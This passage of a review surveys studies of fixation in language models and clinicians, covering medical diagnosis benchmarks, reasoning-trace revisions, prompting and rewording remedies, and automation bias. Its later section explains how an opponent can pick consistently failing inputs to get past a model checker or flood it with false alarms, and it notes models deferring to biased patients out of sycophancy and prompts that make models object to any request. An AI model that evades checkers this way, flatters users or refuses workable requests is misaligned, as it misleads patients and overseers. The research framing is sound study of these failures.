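The newer models may have had an advantage over the older ones because the questions could have entered their training data, although neither mARC study tests for this. Kim and colleagues put the questions online. A preprint of their study appeared in February 2025, and Claude 4.1 Opus came out that August. mkieffer has since posted another copy, with the answers, as *M-ARC* on a data-sharing website.

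Results from another medical test suggest that the concern is realistic. Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, wrote new questions to extend a public test that uses medical images. Four models from 2026 scored 12 to 21 percentage points lower on the new questions than on the public ones. However, the new questions may simply be harder. Claude also answered a quarter of the mARC questions incorrectly, so it can't have reliably memorised all the answers.

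Caution could be a bigger advantage. Of the 100 questions, 53 include an option to seek more information. A model that always chose this option and guessed on the other questions would score about 62% if the option were always right, more than any model in the first study and close to the doctors' average. It would score about 36% if the option were right half the time. Neither study reports how often the option is right, but anyone could count this from the public questions.

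Caution doesn't always help, since o1's mistake about the forehead was an attempt to get another measurement. But a general preference for finding out more could explain part of the improvement, just as a general preference for driving could in the car-wash question. A model that prefers finding out more would fail a version in which the drowsy patient has a brain and needs the scan.

### Changing one fact in a medical history

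In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use pairs of cases. From a large collection of computer-generated patients, they selected those with two diagnoses whose probabilities were less than half a percentage point apart. A language model turned each record into a first-person account, then replaced a detail that supported the first diagnosis with one that supported the second and left the rest unchanged.

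In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain and shortness of breath, and some of his relatives have had a collapsed lung. In the first version he has had one too, so the intended diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second version he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the intended diagnosis is a clot in the lung.

The researchers used three models to check whether each altered case supported its new diagnosis, and kept a pair if at least two agreed. The final set has 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. Four doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%.

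The main measure is the *trap rate*, which is how often a model gives the altered case the same diagnosis as the first case, counting only pairs where it got the first case right. The table shows the trap rate and the results for the other pairs, which are calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | First case right | Altered case: right | Altered case: old diagnosis (trap rate) | Altered case: another diagnosis |
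|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 26% | 47% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Every model repeated the old diagnosis more often than it found the new one. But a low trap rate doesn't mean a model handled the change well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 but got the altered case right equally often, because more of its answers fitted neither version. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest trap rate in the table mainly because its answers were so scattered.

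For the same reason, the results do not support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that larger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned common patterns too well. A weak model that gets the first case right by luck is likely to give a different answer to the second, which lowers its trap rate. The researchers themselves found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness.

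### When the old diagnosis is still reasonable

Repeating the first diagnosis is not always clearly wrong. In the chest-pain case, a previous clot makes a clot in the lung more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of the condition. A doctor would consider both and order tests. The judging models assessed only whether the new diagnosis was "plausible and likely", not whether the evidence excluded the old one.

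The four doctors who checked the quality of the pairs did not try to solve the cases with the intended answers hidden, so MedEinst has no human score to show how clear the evidence is. Even GPT-5 got only 54% of the unaltered cases right, which suggests that many descriptions leave real doubt about the answer.

The trap rate also controls only partly for what a model knows. A model that gets the first case right evidently knows something about the first disease, but it might not know what distinguishes the second. Asking it separately which disease a previous clot makes more likely would help show whether it does.

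### Three ways to miss the evidence

Chen and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and sorted their errors into three types:

- In *blindness*, the model never mentions the changed detail.
- In *underthinking*, it mentions the detail but gives it too little weight and chooses the usual diagnosis.
- In *overthinking*, it explains the detail away, sometimes by inventing a medical mechanism that fits it to the wrong diagnosis.

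For GPT-5 the figures were 35%, 43% and 22%. The paper presents the last two as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 mentioned the detail, but since the three figures add up to 100%, they are probably shares of all its errors. GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own, and human experts checked a sample.

The third type is the best evidence of fixation because the model picks up the conflicting detail but reinterprets it to fit the first idea. Jang and colleagues saw something similar when a model interpreted "permanently infertile" rabbits as only temporarily infertile. Blindness is harder to interpret. A familiar diagnosis may draw attention away from the detail, as the smothered mate did for chess players, but a model could also miss one line in a long history without any such distraction. Apparent underthinking may sometimes be a fair judgement that the new detail does not outweigh the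 other evidence.

Chen and colleagues built a program that makes a model list the evidence and check each possible diagnosis against it. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, the program got both cases right in 24% of pairs, compared with 12% for Qwen3-32B alone. Most of this gain came from better diagnosis in general, since the share of first cases it got right rose from 40% to 69%. When it got the first case right, it also got the altered case right 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B alone. The program had also learned from several hundred similar cases and could search the medical literature, so the checking does not account for the whole gain.

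### Why the two tests disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the doctors on mARC but had a trap rate of 61% on MedEinst. These results are compatible because the tests require different skills. In the mARC example, a single striking fact makes the familiar answer impossible. In MedEinst, the changed fact is often one line in a long history, and it only changes which of two similar diseases is more likely. A model could reliably rule out impossible answers and still give too little weight to a modest clue.

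More than half of the mARC questions offer the option of requesting more information, whereas MedEinst requires a diagnosis even when a sensible doctor would want a scan first. Adding that option to the chest-pain case would show whether a model still chooses the old diagnosis when it doesn't have to give one.

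## Reasoning traces, longer thinking and prompts: what helps a model recover

A model that starts with the wrong diagnosis, riddle answer or travel advice can still recover if it revises its answer before it finishes writing. In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to passages in its reasoning such as "Wait... let's re-evaluate", which sometimes came before a correct answer. Researchers now call these passages "aha moments", by analogy with human insight. Newer studies measure how often they occur and whether they help. Others try to help models recover through longer reasoning, a fresh start or a different prompt.

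### How often models change course

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether models' answers improve when they change course while reasoning. It uses more than a million reasoning traces, most of them from small Qwen and Llama models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) at various stages of training. The models worked on cryptic crossword clues, maths problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out.

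The researchers first looked for traces with words such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had really switched approaches, and on maths problems its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. This method missed switches made without such words, so the true rate of switching may be higher.

By this measure, models changed course in only 6.3% of the traces. The smallest model was right in 2.6% of the traces where it changed course and 16.4% of those where it didn't. But more than four-fifths of its changes occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, so the combined figures make changing course look worse than it was. The table shows the results for each task separately.

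| Model and task | Traces with a change of course | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |

Attempts with a change had an apparent advantage only in crosswords, and when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue, it fell to about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In maths, the smallest model's attempts with a change were still about 8 points less accurate than its other attempts at the same problem.

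Seeing "wait" in a trace is no reason to expect a right answer. But these results do not show that changing course does harm, because a model has most reason to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly. To measure whether changing course helps, researchers would have to compare attempts that share the same bad start, with and without the change.

The study also provides little evidence about DeepSeek-R1, the model that made aha moments famous. The researchers tested it, but the paper reports its rate of change as no more than 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

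In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the smallest model every question again with the added line "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in maths and by less than half a percentage point on the crosswords. It stayed near zero on Rush Hour.

The maths gain depended on how weak the model was. The added line turned about 23% of the model's wrong answers into right ones and about 23% of its right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy went up because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would drop to about 66%. Stronger models may be better at keeping their right answers, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that telling them to reconsider everything would help.

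### Right answers that models find and drop

Models sometimes write the right answer in their working but give a different one, whereas a person stuck on the word puzzle *tennis, same, head* doesn't think of the answer, *match*.

In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on Japanese children's riddles, which rely on puns, numbers that sound like words, or the parts of written characters. On 120 of these riddles, people averaged 52.9% correct. Models built for extended reasoning averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%, although GPT-5 did about as well as people.

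For four models, the researchers checked whether the reasoning trace behind each wrong answer contained the correct answer. It did in 5% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% for Claude Opus 4, 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39% for Grok 4.

Some of these matches may be accidental, because the search only matched characters. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so a short answer can appear inside a longer word. A model may also mention a word without considering it as an answer. Searching each trace for the answer to a different riddle would show how often accidental matches occur.

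If most of the matches are real, Smith's retrieval account doesn't fit these failures, because the right word comes up but the model doesn't select it. Making the wrong answer less prominent would not be enough, because the model would still have to select better among its candidates.

In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) followed this process more closely with 400 picture puzzles in Chinese and English. In one, the letters M and A sit inside a large E, and the answer is *Maine* ("M-A-in-E"). The researchers split the reasoning of 11 models into steps. With help from other models, they scored how good the current answer was at each step, how many of the clues it used, and whether the clues supported it.

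Models often found improvements and then abandoned them. GPT-5.5 failed to keep 8% of its improvements, and Doubao 2.1 Pro failed to keep 60%. After pointing out that a clue didn't fit their answer, models also kept the answer and made no real improvement in 11% to 33% of cases, depending on the model.

On balance, though, revising their answers helped these models. Guo and colleagues compared the first answer a model favoured with its final answer, where both were visible, and the final answers were more accurate for all 11 models. This comparison is more informative than one between traces with and without the word "wait", because it follows the same attempt from beginning to end. Qwen 3.8 Max had the clearest gain in absolute numbers, correcting 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changing 6 of 101 right ones to wrong. But the gain was under 3 points for six of the models, and every model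 left most of its wrong first answers uncorrected.

### A fresh start without the earlier reasoning

A model may keep a wrong answer because it cannot find a better one, or because its earlier reasoning keeps leading it back to the same answer. To separate these explanations, Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models just after each had detected a conflict with its current answer, then let them continue under two conditions.

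In the first condition, the model kept all its earlier reasoning. In the second, the researchers deleted that reasoning but left the picture, the task and a standardised summary of the clues and the conflict. The table shows the results for cases where the model's current answer was wrong.

| | Kept the wrong answer | Found the right answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | 34 | 6 | 20 |
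| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning deleted | 15 | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | 21 | 5 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning deleted | 4 | 7 | 33 |

Deleting the reasoning made both models much less likely to keep the wrong answer. Similarly, the small models that kept repeating a failed tool call mostly stopped when a description of the problem replaced the call. In both cases, the earlier text seems to have led the model to repeat its mistake.

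The experiment resembles a test of the forgetting account of human incubation, except that deleting text removes the wrong idea at once, whereas people forget gradually. The results support part of that account, since the models returned to the wrong answer less often after it was deleted. A break also led people to more solutions, but the two models found only five and two more right answers after the deletion, and neither increase was statistically significant.

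The wrong answer usually persisted without blocking a right answer that the model could otherwise have reached, so most cases don't count as fixation. With only 60 and 44 cases, a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Deleting the reasoning also shortened the context, which may explain some of the effect.

A fresh start also discards good ideas along with bad ones. When the current answer was right, deleting the reasoning raised errors from 1 to 4 in 22 cases for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and from 4 to 9 in 31 cases for Qwen 3.8 Max. These increases are too small to rule out chance, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which cases need a fresh start.

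Many of the remaining failures probably came from misreading the pictures, in which case abandoning a wrong answer may not be enough to find the right one. When the researchers added a description of each picture's contents, accuracy on 100 puzzles rose by 14 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 10 for Qwen 3.8 Max and 16 for Claude Opus 4.8. Adding a hint about the type of trick then made little consistent difference (+5, +1 and −2 points).

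Guo and colleagues also let each model make three separate attempts and then choose among the answers. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer at least once in 16 of 60 cases, twice as often as with the reasoning. But it chose that answer in only 10 of those 16 cases, so it got no more right than it had with a single fresh attempt. Finding the answer was only part of the difficulty, as it was with the Japanese riddles.

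### Does longer reasoning help?

Extended reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a mistake. It greatly improved GPT-5's results on *Connections* puzzles and helped a small Llama model ignore distracting letters. But it helped much less with card sorting, and it made one Qwen model worse at *Connections*. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that on some tasks with distracting material, more reasoning made models less accurate.

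One possible reason for the difference is that some answers are easier for a model to check. In *Connections*, a tempting false group leaves 12 words that don't sort into three groups, so a model that keeps working will run into the problem. An altered riddle has no such check. Once a model has decided that "permanently infertile" is a mistake, nothing in the usual rabbit calculation contradicts that decision, so longer reasoning can produce a more detailed defence of the wrong answer.

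Comparisons between different models are much weaker evidence. The reasoning models in Mizumoto and colleagues' study did better than the others, but they may have had better training. In *AhaPro*, Kimi K3 wrote about 19,000 characters per puzzle and solved 48%, while Qwen 3.8 Max wrote about 1,300 and solved 57%. A long trace doesn't guarantee success, but these figures can't show how either model would have done with a longer or shorter trace.

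Prompting a model to reason differs from giving it a reasoning mode. When Li and colleagues added "Think step by step" to their matched pairs of everyday questions, none of the four models became noticeably better at telling when a hidden requirement applied. At least one, DeepSeek R1, already reasons at length before it answers, so the instruction could add little.

A trace may also give a false impression of why a model recovered or failed. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which some steps that looked like checking had little effect on the final answer. Their own experiment partly avoids this problem. They deleted the reasoning and ran the model again, so they could measure its influence on the next answer without having to trust its content.

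### Getting a model to state the goal first

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, used the car-wash question to test several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 runs per prompt. The model never recommended driving when it had no instructions or when the prompt only told it to act as an expert adviser.

Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the success rate to 30%. STAR alone, a method popular for job interviews, raised it to 85%. It told the model to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. With both STAR and the facts, the model succeeded 95% of the time.

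The task step seems to have mattered most. In all 17 successful runs with STAR alone, the model described the task in terms of the car, for example as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, walking no longer fits the task. The same information about the parked car helped much less when the model didn't have to state the task.

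Jo also suggests that STAR makes wrong answers harder to correct, because the model has already built an argument for them. But the evidence is only four failed runs, and in two of them the model corrected its answer when Jo asked how the car would get washed.

The STAR steps can help much less when the prompt contains many other instructions. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short STAR prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 runs. Jo then tested the model with the prompt from a working interview-coaching product, which contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

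Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply from a separate informal test fits this explanation well. It began "Short answer: Walk", then reasoned soundly through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those instructions. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, and either could have interfered. Extended reasoning was off in these runs. With it on, the model could have worked through the problem before writing "Short answer", so the result may not apply to models that normally reason first. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score came from the prompt.

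### When added suspicion looks like success

Jo's two studies used only the version of the question where driving is the right answer, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored 100%.

A prompt can seem to help a model recover when it only makes the model favor one answer more often. Suppose a model recommends driving in 60% of cases where the car is needed and 10% of cases where it isn't, and a new prompt raises those rates to 85% and 35%. On a test that includes only cases where the car is needed, the model's score rises by 25 points. But the difference between the two rates, which measures how well the model tells the cases apart, stays at 50 points.

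The prompts tested on SaliTrap, the set of plans that can't work, have this problem. Wu and colleagues told two models either to check first whether the plan was feasible, to state a verdict on its feasibility before going further, or to bear in mind that the request might rest on something impossible. All three instructions helped both models avoid substantially more traps. Asking for a check worked best. Requiring a verdict worked least well, perhaps because models sometimes wrote one as a formality and then ignored it.

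These gains may be real, but SaliTrap contains no workable plans, so the prompts may only have made the models more likely to object to any request.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to stop models from falling back on remembered puzzle solutions by adding prohibitions to the prompt, such as "Do not make assumptions about missing information" and "Do not use any external knowledge". Accuracy on the 149 altered puzzles rose by between 4.7 percentage points for a Llama model and 10.1 for InternLM, or about 7 to 15 more puzzles per model.

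They report these gains only for the altered puzzles, so the same prohibitions might have made the models worse at the originals. Some of the altered puzzles also need outside knowledge, such as how long a lion can survive without food. The prompts included rules about answer format, which may have made right answers easier to mark as correct without improving the reasoning.

### Prompts tested on matched pairs

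Li and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring prompts on both versions of each question. They tested "Think step by step", an instruction to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and an instruction to break the goal into steps or resources. They ran all three on four models and registered the 12 comparisons in advance, so they could not select only the favorable results afterwards.

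In the only comparison that showed a reliable benefit, breaking the goal into steps improved DeepSeek R1's selectivity, the difference between its two rates, by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

The effect of instructing GPT-5.4 to list conditions depended on the test. On the researchers' larger set of 500 questions, the instruction raised the share of questions the model answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, it hardly changed how often the model identified a real requirement, but the model acted on an absent one about 5 points more often, and its selectivity fell by 0.04.

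An overall score can also hide a decline. The same instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the larger set from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions with a hidden requirement and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on those without one. The prompt made the model worse at spotting requirements, although the total alone would suggest that it had helped.

The largest side effect came from a fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 acted on requirements that weren't there 31 points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its score on questions with a real requirement barely changed, so a test made up only of those questions would not have revealed the problem.

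Grading can also reward a model for assuming a hidden requirement that does not apply. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers in cases where the requirement did not apply. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 answers correctly.

These results don't settle whether prompts can help, because the four models already chose the required action between 87% and 100% of the time when the requirement applied. A prompt that helped them account for the requirement could therefore improve their scores only a little. GPT-5.4 still missed about half of the requirements to bring something along, as in the car-wash question, and the STAR prompt might help there. Testing it on those questions and their matched versions would show whether it makes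 the model take the need for the car into account or just favor driving.

### Rewording the problem

Another remedy is to restate the problem, as people often do with a hard one before they try to solve it.

*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on ordinary maths, logic and coding problems, using eight models. A model rewrote each problem without seeing the answer. Some rewrites divided the problem into explicit smaller goals, some recast it as a different kind of task, and others removed the story to expose the structure.

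Average accuracy rose from 56.0% on the original problems to 83.6% when the researchers counted only the best version of each problem. But they needed the answers to identify the best version, and a solver with several versions also gets several attempts.

To see how much the extra attempts contributed, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini further. It had solved 43.7% of the original problems. It solved 54.8% at least once in six attempts at the original wording, 60.3% when it could try the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% with the three kinds of rewrite. So the rewrites did more than provide extra attempts, although a user would still need a way to pick the correct answer.

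Choosing rewrites in advance recovered only a little of this gain. The researchers worked out which kind of rewrite suited which kind of problem, then had a model use that guidance on 1,064 new problems. The model rewrote 18.7% of them. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points on those, but only from 61.7% to 63.8% across all the new problems. Without the guidance, the model's rewrites lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on the problems it changed.

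None of these problems was deliberately misleading. Rewording might help more with misleading ones, since models did better when Malek and colleagues reworded their easy versions of famous puzzles. But in that study, the change to each puzzle was already known before the rewording, and people checked the reworded versions.

A model that rewrites a question for itself may leave out "permanently infertile" if it takes the words for a mistake, and the solver then won't receive the fact that rules out the familiar answer. Zhang and colleagues required every rewrite to keep all the conditions of the original and used GPT-4o to check most of them, but a checking model could make the same mistake. Someone would therefore need to compare the rewrite of a misleading problem with the original word by word.

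## Inputs built to mislead: what fixation means for people and models that check work

Someone who compares a rewritten problem with the original is checking another solver's work. Doctors also check diagnoses that AI suggests, and models grade other models' answers. These checkers can fixate too, and the danger is greater when someone has built the input to mislead them.

### When an opponent chooses the problem

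A model's average score is a reasonable guide to how often it will go wrong on similar questions that arrive by chance, but a poor one when an opponent picks the questions, because the opponent can try many, keep one that causes a mistake, and reuse it.

This works best when the mistake is consistent, as it should be if the model is fixated. CORE-100, Li and colleagues' set of matched everyday questions, has 400 prompts, counting all versions, and each model answered every prompt seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 got 380 of them right every time and the other 20 wrong almost every time. An opponent who found one of those 20 could rely on it. An occasional mistake is less useful, although someone who can keep resubmitting the same input needs it to work only once.

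Mistakes also cluster by type of requirement. GPT-5.4 missed 8% of the hidden requirements in CORE-100, and all its misses involved things that have to be at the destination, such as the car at the car wash. If an opponent asked only questions of that kind, it would miss 53% of the requirements. DeepSeek R1's miss rate would rise from 4% to 15%, while Claude Opus 4.6 would still miss none.

SaliTrap, the set of plans that can't work, gives an idea of what a deliberate search can find, because Wu and colleagues kept only items that a strong model had already failed. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap on 44.5% of them and DeepSeek R1 on 23.8%, although both handled at least 96% of the hidden requirements in CORE-100. The search probably explains only part of this difference, because in SaliTrap a model has to raise the problem itself and then refuse to do the calculation, while in CORE-100 it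 only has to choose between two options.

### How suspicious should a checker be?

A checker can miss a trap or see one that isn't there, and its total error depends on how common traps are. Let *t* be the share of inputs that are traps. As before, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> are how often a model chooses the required action when the requirement applies and when it doesn't. Then:

error = *t*(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − *t*)*p*<sub>R</sub>

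The first part counts missed traps and the second counts false alarms. In CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 had a *p*<sub>A</sub> of 1.00 and a *p*<sub>R</sub> of 0.18, while DeepSeek R1 had 0.96 and 0.12. The table shows the errors each model would make at different trap rates.

| Share of inputs that are traps | 5% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
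| DeepSeek R1 | 11.6% | 9.6% | 7.2% | 4.8% |

Claude makes more errors until 60% of the inputs are traps, and fewer after that. The crossing point is approximate, because using one more decimal place moves it to about 64%, and a new set of questions could move it further.

The formula weights both errors equally, but one is often worse than the other. If missing a trap is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the more suspicious model becomes the better choice once traps make up 13% of the inputs.

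In ordinary use, nobody sets the trap rate on purpose, and it is probably low. DeepSeek R1 would then be the better checker unless missing a trap were much worse than raising a false alarm. An opponent who wants to get one bad input past the checker doesn't care about false alarms, so the important figure is the checker's miss rate on the traps the opponent would choose. If those all involved bringing something to the destination, DeepSeek R1 would miss 15% of them, and the crossing point would fall from 60% to about 29% if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

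An opponent could also exploit a suspicious checker by sending it many harmless inputs that look like traps. The checker would object so often that people might stop heeding its warnings. The best level of suspicion depends on who controls how often traps appear and what they want, so a checker tuned on ordinary inputs may be badly tuned for hostile ones.

### Experts who miss what they are not looking for

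In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. In the last set, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and others like it. Missing a gorilla doesn't necessarily make someone a bad radiologist, because a gorilla has no medical meaning. But in another study, 50 radiologists looked for nodules in scans that also showed a large breast mass, and 33 failed to report the mass.

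Radiologists can usually see missed lesions when they know what to look for. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, routine readings missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists looking for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, which means most of the missed lesions were visible. However, every patient had lesions, so a radiologist who reported one on every scan would have got a perfect score.

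Experience does not always help. Anaesthetists and senior medical students watched a video of an operation in which the patient's head moved. The students were more likely to notice the movement (83%) than the anaesthetists (42%). Hults and colleagues suggest that students may be less selective about what they watch because they have a weaker sense of what matters.

These results resemble the finding that chess players kept looking at the squares of the familiar mate, but most don't show fixation as defined here. A radiologist searching for nodules misses other things because the task directs attention away from them, not because the radiologist is holding on to a wrong answer.

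Holding on to an early diagnosis is closer to fixation. In one case that Hults and colleagues describe, 12 ophthalmologists had to look for signs of a melanoma and rule it out, and 11 missed signs of iron poisoning from a piece of metal. In another, a patient diagnosed with tuberculosis died of a lymphoma that doctors had not found, possibly because the two diseases looked alike in a tissue sample. But such cases have no matched version without the first diagnosis, so it's unclear how many doctors would have missed the second problem anyway.

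### When an AI's suggestion is the lure

A doctor who checks an AI's answer has a possible diagnosis in mind from the start. If that diagnosis is wrong, it can draw the doctor into the same mistake. Researchers call the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it *automation bias*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles Luchins's experiment. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers did not test whether the ten correct suggestions affected the results, which would require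 a second group whose early suggestions were sometimes wrong.

Training in using AI may not be enough to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed up to six cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received suggestions without errors, and the other half received deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

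The doctors who received flawed suggestions gave the right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points. Because only half of their cases contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. The suggestions were optional, and about 70% of the participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

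This trial and the mammogram study both compare wrong advice with right advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. To separate the two, researchers need to know how the same people would do without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what they had achieved without advice, so wrong advice can itself do harm.

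In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence because they recorded each doctor's answer before and after the doctor saw the AI's. They asked 46 doctors, nearly all dermatologists, 16 questions each. After answering, the doctors saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The table, calculated from the reported counts, separates the questions by whether the AI was right.

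| | AI right (644 answers) | AI wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing the AI's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Doctor right afterwards | 90% | 34% |

The AI helped overall, raising the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when it was wrong, it led them to abandon 17 of the 48 right answers they had just given. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these reversals, although some of the first answers may have been lucky guesses.

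Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. This fits the idea that a stronger lure does more harm, but Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources, so doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

### Is it sensible to accept the suggestion?

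The AI in this study was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer it gave than they did by using their own judgement. It is often reasonable to change one's mind when a more accurate adviser gives a well-supported answer.

By the same figures, the doctors ended up with the right answer on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, and with a wrong answer on 10% of those it got right. If those rates held, their review would improve on the AI alone once more than about 24% of its answers were wrong. An opponent who could choose the questions might push the AI's error rate past that point, but could also choose wrong answers that appear to have support, the kind the doctors resisted least.

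In normal use, good AI systems may cause few such errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, pathologists became less accurate by adopting the AI's error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong, and the 10% matters more if someone can cause the AI's errors on purpose.

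Some results that researchers label as bias may also be reasonable use of advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In such studies, the weight that people give to advice is:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

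An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own initial estimates did. The researchers call this anchoring, but averaging two independent estimates is sensible if both are about equally good.

A clearer sign of harm is that about 7% of the assessments were correct at first and wrong after the AI gave bad advice, though some of these might have changed over two weeks without any advice. Experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, which didn't make these reversals more common but did make the errors larger.

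Confidence is not a reliable warning of error either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

### Models that check answers

Models can also follow misleading text when they solve a problem for someone else. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical questions, presented in a single message, as an ordinary conversation, or as a conversation in which a simulated patient expressed biased beliefs. The biased beliefs markedly lowered accuracy in all six models. Ordinary conversation changed a model's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, so talking to a patient was not enough to cause the drop.

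The remark about the couch's light grey cover hardly affected the models in CORE-100, so extra text doesn't always matter. The biased patients, however, gave the models a reason to favour a particular conclusion. Some models may have deferred to the patient out of sycophancy rather than because the suggestion blocked a better idea.

Li and colleagues' study shows that a model can go wrong in the same way when it checks answers. As the grader, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes with neutral instructions, but notes about the hidden requirement led it to reject nearly every correct answer where the requirement was absent. Where the notes applied, it graded all 360 answers correctly.

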